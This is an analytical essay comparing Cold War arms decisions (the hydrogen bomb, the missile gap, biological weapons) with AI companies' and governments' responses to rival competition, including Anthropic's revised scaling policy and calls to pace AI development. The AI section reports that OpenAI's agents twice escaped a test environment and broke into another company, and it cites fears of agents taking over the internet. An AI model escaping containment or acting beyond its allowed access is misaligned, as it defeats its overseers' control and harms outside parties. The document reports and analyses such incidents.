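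In York's "worst plausible" version, the Americans learn of the Soviet test of August 1953 from its fallout and start a crash program. The Soviets test their two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they really did. At the pace of the real program, the Americans would have tested something like Mike by April 1956. York thinks they could have done it as early as September 1955, because by then they would have had much better computers and the results of the boosting tests. At worst, the United States would have been a few months behind. York argues that this gap would have mattered little, because going from a first test to a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more production capacity.

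York thinks another version is more likely, in which the Soviets would not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958 because no American test would have shown them that a much better design existed. In either version, the United States would also have had its atomic stockpile and the 500-kiloton King bomb. By the two-thirds rule, seven or eight bombs of King's size would devastate about as much area as Mike.

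York also thinks that American restraint might well have delayed the key ideas behind the Super until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, and they might have dealt with the weapon successfully. York puts the chance of that well below 50 percent, but thinks the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

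Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees with him about the politics. In his view, a president who had renounced the bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered the heaviest political damage. This objection to York's policy holds even if the country would have been safe, because Congress and the public might have responded to a Soviet test with something more drastic than a measured effort to catch up.

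### What the Soviet records add

Soviet records that emerged after the Cold War weaken York's assumption that the 1953 bomb would have had no real effect on the balance of power. American experts long dismissed the bomb as a dead end. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) shows that it was a usable weapon, about the size and weight of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki but 20 times as powerful. Soviet designers also planned a larger version, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, and had it ready for testing by August 1955. They set it aside only because the two-stage design was better.

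If the United States had held back, the Soviets might therefore have had a megaton bomb in 1955 even without discovering the two-stage design. This possibility is the best technical reply to York. But that bomb needed about four times as much nuclear material as the first two-stage bomb, so the Soviets could not have made many quickly. Each would have destroyed a little more than twice the area that King could. The bomb would have alarmed Americans and put their president under great pressure, but the United States could still have retaliated.

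Other Soviet evidence supports York. German Goncharov worked on the Soviet bomb and later wrote its history using files from the Russian Presidential Archive. His *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces the early work to reports from spies in the West. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs handed over documents on the Super, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that the Americans might be about to make major advances. In June they ordered their own scientists to study whether such a bomb was feasible. But the American work had low priority and had produced no practical result, so Moscow too was reacting to a lead it overestimated.

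By mid-1949 Soviet scientists had recommendations for a larger hydrogen bomb program, but Goncharov finds in *The Race Accelerates* that the leadership made no new decision until Truman announced the American program. Soviet officials discussed the subject within four days, and on 26 February 1950 they formally resolved to build the bomb. Bundy, writing before these records were available, had seen no evidence of Soviet hesitation.

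If Truman had decided against building the hydrogen bomb, his restraint would probably have slowed the Soviet program rather than stopped it. Andrei Sakharov had thought of the Layer Cake design in 1948, and the Soviet atomic bomb test of August 1949 completed a more urgent task. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb*, Sakharov later dismissed the idea that the United States could have reached an agreement with Moscow not to build the weapon.

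York was also partly right about how American tests helped the Soviets. Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike's fallout, which York suspected had helped them. But the size of the Bravo explosion convinced them that an effective design existed and that it was neither of the two they had been developing, which left a two-stage bomb. In March and April 1954, within weeks of the test, they worked out how to use radiation for the compression. They might have found this method later without Bravo, because one of them had been pressing for a two-stage design since 1952 and Fuchs had passed on an early version of the radiation idea.

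### The proposal nobody studied

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between his two options but should have had a third. Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither country could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and the United States had just shown that it could detect a Soviet nuclear explosion from a distance. The ban would therefore not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin was sure to refuse. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's aide on atomic energy, told an interviewer for the Truman Library that Stalin would never have accepted an agreement "that had any teeth in it".

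A test ban might have failed too. Stalin could have refused it or used it to gain time for theoretical work. But a refusal would have done the United States little harm, since it could have gone ahead with its own program after a short delay. Bundy finds no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, or that Acheson ever studied it. Truman wanted to decide before the secret debate became public, and officials were too focused on whether the Soviets could build the bomb to ask whether both sides could be kept from testing it.

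### The missile gap

The Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and they did. In the late 1950s American analysts applied similar reasoning to long-range missiles and were badly wrong. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many ICBMs it would deploy.

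| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 missiles by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962, if Moscow chose to build them |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with no marked increase expected in the following months |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviets probably had four operational launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. By then the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as submarines that carried 16 missiles each.

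Analysts based the early forecasts on what Soviet factories could produce, because they had little evidence of actual production. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, took hours to prepare and needed an elaborate launch site, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better model. They put more effort into shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. Khrushchev hid the shortage of ICBMs by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

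American U-2 spy planes did not find the missing missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so an analyst who expected hundreds of missiles could assume they were in the areas the planes had missed. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2. Satellites that began returning film that August covered far more ground, and by September 1961 they had shown that most of the suspected launch sites did not exist.

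Several groups benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its intelligence staff usually gave the highest estimates. In June 1961 it estimated that the Soviets had 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower figure does not prove that they were more objective. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind, and Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Eisenhower doubted the gap but would not reveal the spy flights that gave him reason to. Khrushchev also gained while the bluff lasted, because it made his threats over Berlin more frightening.

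The fear had some basis in 1958. American bombers stood on a small number of airfields, and several hundred Soviet missiles might have destroyed many of them before they could take off. Dispersing the bombers and keeping some on alert made sense, and would have been useful against a smaller force too. The scale of the later missile buildup is harder to justify. The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead, but went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. One of Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962 was to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. American efforts to close a gap that did not exist had helped put the Soviets at a real disadvantage, much as the security dilemma would predict.

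### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. Between 1971 and 1973 the military destroyed its stocks, including anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. Nixon did not make any of this conditional on Soviet behavior. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of these weapons but has no inspection system.

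The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with the military laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they did not learn how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

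American restraint on biological weapons did not persuade Moscow to hold back. Acheson had doubted that restraint on the hydrogen bomb would do so. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a fraud until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

Yet giving up biological weapons seems to have weakened the United States very little militarily. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that uses them, which makes them hard to rely on in battle. They did have military potential, since American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that a plane could spread an agent over a very large area. But Nixon did not need them to deter a biological attack. According to the speechwriter William Safire, he said the United States would answer one with nuclear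 weapons. Oppenheimer's majority had made the same argument against building the Super in 1949.

The Soviet lead also had limited value because it was secret. A government cannot threaten others with a weapon it denies having, and there is no good evidence that Moscow used its germ weapons to win any concession from the United States. The lead would have mattered in a major war, when Soviet forces might have used plague or smallpox against people with little protection. That was a serious danger, but an American stockpile could not have treated the victims. Vaccines, drugs and better intelligence would have helped more, and Nixon's decision allowed all of them. A defender of the old program could reply that a threat of nuclear retaliation is less believable after a small or deniable germ attack. That objection has some merit, though the United States could also have made a limited reply with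 conventional weapons.

Nixon had another reason to stop developing biological weapons. They are cheap compared with nuclear weapons, and American research could have shown poorer countries how to make them. The United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from a weapon that would let weaker states threaten it.

### How much a lead was worth

American officials thought Moscow had hundreds of missiles that it had not built, and they underestimated a germ weapons program that it was hiding. A government that does not know what its rival is doing cannot make itself safe just by assuming the worst. That assumption gave Moscow a reason to speed up its own weapons work in 1950, and it produced a false alarm in 1958.

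Soviet cheating on biological weapons is strong evidence against relying on promises nobody can check. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because other countries can detect a large hydrogen bomb test by collecting its debris, while a germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory.

The damage from falling behind also depended on whether the weapon could stop the other side from hitting back. Five hundred Soviet missiles in 1961 might have threatened the American bomber force when few missile submarines were at sea. Neither a Soviet hydrogen bomb a few months ahead of the American one nor a secret stock of anthrax would have threatened it. In the decision rule, the harm from rival advantage would have been large for the missiles and much smaller for the other two weapons.

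Even a monopoly on atomic bombs was less useful to the United States than many people expected. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had used the bomb against Japan in 1945, but Japan was already losing the war and had no comparable way to strike back.

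## How do AI companies respond to warnings when a rival might get ahead?

In 1950 Truman's advisers feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have a similar fear about one another. Several of their leaders warn that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can check it, and fear this could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In 2026 it replaced that promise with others that depend on what its competitors do.

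### The promise of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

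In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider giving personal views points out that the company could always revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But the writer grants that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to the policy.

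The promise was fairly easy to keep at first. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and found that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost. It expected the next levels of protection to be much harder.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The old version required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic explains in the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief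 science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic claimed that a pause would have a serious downside, because the company would lose influence over a dangerous technology, and would prevent little harm, because other companies' models could cause the same harm anyway. Together these claims make a stronger argument than the fear of losing customers. But Anthropic conceded in the same passage that no such situation had yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it thought one was likely enough to prepare for.

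When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described three other difficulties. The first was that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

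Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. RAND, a research organization, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

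These difficulties explain the change only in combination with the fear of rivals. If a company promises to pause when it cannot build adequate safeguards, learning that it may be unable to build them is a reason to expect a pause. Dropping the promise makes sense only if pausing would be worse than continuing, and Anthropic's argument that it would be worse was about competitors. Ambiguous evidence made it harder to persuade others, but Anthropic says that it took precautions itself when it was unsure.

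### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its Appendix A covers three scenarios and contains competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises that bind a company only if its rivals are behind or are taking similar precautions.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
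| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, if needed, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

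"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic links it to AI that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. In July it specified that progress must actually speed up, so AI tools that only made up for a slowdown from other causes would not count.

Anthropic may be close to this standard. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR may have used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, so its finding does not show that Anthropic has met the standard.

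Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead would keep it from rushing while it has a clear lead, but the commitment weakens as rivals catch up and would not stop a close race. If Anthropic had a four-month lead and spent all of it on safety work, it would then be free to continue, even if it still could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

Appendix A also does not require Anthropic to delay when rivals are close and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic has a duty to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so the duty does not apply if one is careless or too secretive for Anthropic to tell. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often know too little to be sure which scenario applies.

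Anthropic may still pause in other cases, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it has not promised to. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it clarified this freedom in April, after readers pointed out that the February text was unclear. The 2023 promise was meant to hold when stopping would be expensive. Under the current policy, Anthropic's leaders would have to decide whether to pause while a rival was gaining on them.

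### What OpenAI and Google allowed for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind had already published safety policies that could depend on what rivals did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to conclude that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific, stating that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar measures.

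OpenAI's safeguards applied unless a rival's release gave it grounds to relax them. Anthropic's Appendix A requires a delay only when there is good evidence that rivals are behind or being careful. OpenAI's clause therefore put more of the burden on the company that wanted to go ahead. OpenAI has since announced it will rewrite its rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

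### Calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or temporarily stop together. Anthropic had recently dropped its promise to pause alone. Clark and Favaro warned that AI might be approaching the ability to design its own successors (Quartz, 2026). They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not propose using it immediately.

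In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it.

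By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and Google DeepMind. No employees of SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the petition too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

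Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may be too pessimistic, because a company that races alone is also exposed to the danger it creates. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each company should always race, and only penalties could stop them. But the danger might reduce the value of racing alone to 2, and then each company should slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

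If racing alone is worth 2, less than both companies slowing down, reliable inspections could end the race because each company could see that the other had slowed. If it is worth 4, a company would gain more by racing even after learning that its rival had stopped. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is therefore much easier to believe if the company fears the technology as much as its leaders say.

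### The essay of 12 September

In January, Dario Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing its development was impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with his position in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

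Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

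He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would need government support because they raise legal problems.
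- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The only binding commitment was Anthropic's, to let in embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. METR began the work that fall. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they could help rivals verify a later agreement. Puel notes that no AI company had committed to unilateral steps of this kind before, and calls the steps modest.

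Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the essay almost as soon as it appeared, but their support did not oblige them to slow anything down. Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Both companies have held back some work without an agreement that others would do the same.

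| When | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude model, for about six months | Doubts about its safety, and reluctance to start a race |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Public release of its Mythos model | The model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned training run of this kind | The Hugging Face break-in, and tests of a coming model's hacking ability |
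| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, for a second time | Its agents had escaped a secure test environment again |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment work |

OpenAI's partial pause in August affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. The pause did not solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's security upgrades had proved insufficient.

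These pauses show that a company can stop some of its training even when its rivals have not agreed to stop theirs. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, which it had good reason to fix even without a wider warning about AI. So its pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would act on a warning about harm that has not yet happened.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. The company moved staff into security and monitoring and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It planned to begin training in January but would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress.

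Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times takes the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei defending six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

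Amodei would like much more time than six weeks. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. He may have other reasons for not waiting that long alone, such as lost revenue and delays to medical advances, but fear of rivals probably accounts for much of the difference.

It is hard to say how much a delay hurts an AI company. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei described the new measures. This suggests investors were not alarmed, but one morning of trading is too little evidence to judge what a year's delay would do.

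Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude just before ChatGPT appeared, and arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. This supports Anthropic's view that one company's restraint does not stop the others. But Anthropic was still worth almost $1 trillion by 2026 and could pay for plenty of safety research. A delay might hurt a company much more now that several have similar products.

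### A proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced the delay and proposed federal legislation. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

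A law of this kind would reduce companies' fear of domestic rivals, since it would bind them all. If every American company had to wait 60 to 90 days, Anthropic could wait that long without falling behind OpenAI, but it would still have to worry about foreign companies.

OpenAI has accepted the general idea of shared limits. In its endorsement of the July petition, which Mowshowitz quotes, it said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace. It hoped to help develop the tools for this with other companies, in an effort led by the American government.

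### An excuse or a real constraint?

Some critics think the calls for a slowdown serve business interests. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, days after confidentially filing to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that skeptics saw the call as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing toward it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also points to the timing. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger adds that a pause would suit a company already earning billions of dollars, because its revenue would continue while competitors stood still.

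The timing is weak evidence, because a company preparing to go public still has to make its other announcements at some point. The blogger's objection is stronger, because a pause in development would leave existing products on sale and so favor whichever company was ahead when it began. That gives the leading company a reason to want a pause, but it doesn't make the company's warning false. A delay that applies only to Anthropic is harder to explain as a way of holding back competitors.

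Other critics say Anthropic is racing toward the danger it warns about. In November, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to build self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

In his second essay, Amodei answered this kind of criticism by describing a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract employees and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He acknowledged that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up. He also said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead,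 and would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing others into both. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are not good enough. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, since Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still set an example.

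A company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission, as past delays show. But companies may need the government's help to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. The signers of the July petition asked for that kind of help. If the companies get it and still refuse to wait, they will find it much harder to blame their rivals.

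## How do governments use competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down?

American officials say they cannot pause AI development because companies in China would continue, and some also cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. Technology companies and investors had made the same argument for years, mostly against rules much milder than a pause.

### What companies asked for

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began citing Chinese competition in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the companies used this argument to pursue very different goals.

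| Who | What they wanted in the name of competing with China |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, 2024 | Defeat of a California AI safety bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
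| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports to China |
| Nvidia, which designs the chips | Looser limits on chip exports to China |

Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build human-level AI. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Even those who agree that there is a race can disagree about what a government should do. Amodei and Nvidia both said they wanted America to win, but they disagreed about whether China should be able to buy American chips.

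The companies stood to gain from their requests, but that does not make their claims about China false. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, so it has interests too.

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, so the veto is poor evidence that fear of China decided the outcome.

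Opponents of California's SB 1047 relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments, while national security carried more weight with federal politicians, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The investor Marc Andreessen said that officials who favored regulation changed their tone when he brought up China. Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance.

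### "Winning the Race"

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked an order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, his AI adviser, defended the decision by saying that the order had hampered American companies with no consideration of whether China would hamper its own.

That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. In it, officials proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up data center construction. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the plan with the administration's decision to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, which angered many national security experts. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. This strategy is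 coherent, but it shows the administration was willing to trade some of America's lead for other advantages.

The plan also affected the debate in China. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this line made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules there. American officials were citing Chinese ambition as a reason to avoid such rules at home, but their talk of dominance was weakening the people most likely to restrain that ambition.

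### The order Trump would not sign

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street bank leaders to an urgent meeting to warn them about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House then drafted an executive order on advanced AI. The order would have let companies give national security agencies access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and would have directed the government to use such models to strengthen its cyber defenses.

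Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI in front of technology executives on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He did not say which parts of the order he objected to, according to Reuters' *UPDATE 5-Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026).

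Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. He warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to press accounts described in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly made similar calls. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

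This argument applied only weakly to the order. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft stated that it created no licensing requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the system. A government preview might delay a model's release and cost its developer some revenue, but the company could train its next model during those 90 days.

Sacks had a better objection. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he feared voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. This is a reasonable worry about how regulation grows, but it depends on a guess about future American governments and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

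Trump may also have had reasons unrelated to China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", according to *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and some of Nextgov's sources gave that as an explanation for the delay in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Federal agencies were also fighting over which of them would do the testing. Trump publicly gave China as his reason, but it is impossible to tell whether he would have signed without that concern.

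### "The Chinese won't pause"

In June, Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He made the point more strongly on 8 September, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

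Bessent spoke during a week of unusually blunt warnings, collected in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause the week before, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

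In the decision rule's terms, Bessent was claiming that the cost of responding (C) was so large that no warning could justify a pause unless China paused too. But if AI killed everyone, nothing else would matter either. When both outcomes are that bad, a government has to compare how likely each is and how much a pause would change those chances, a comparison missing from Bessent's remark.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, took the same position a week later. He said the US could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes his remarks from a Reuters report. These two claims fit together poorly, because many of the people asking for help to slow down worked at those companies.

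Trump went further in mid-September and called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". If he believes that, he does not need competition with China as a reason to reject a pause, because he has rejected the warning itself.

By early November Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which quotes the interview, he also said China had no such restrictions. In fact, Chinese companies must pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model, although the rules do not cover changes made afterward (Hajdari, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any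 form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### What Washington did anyway

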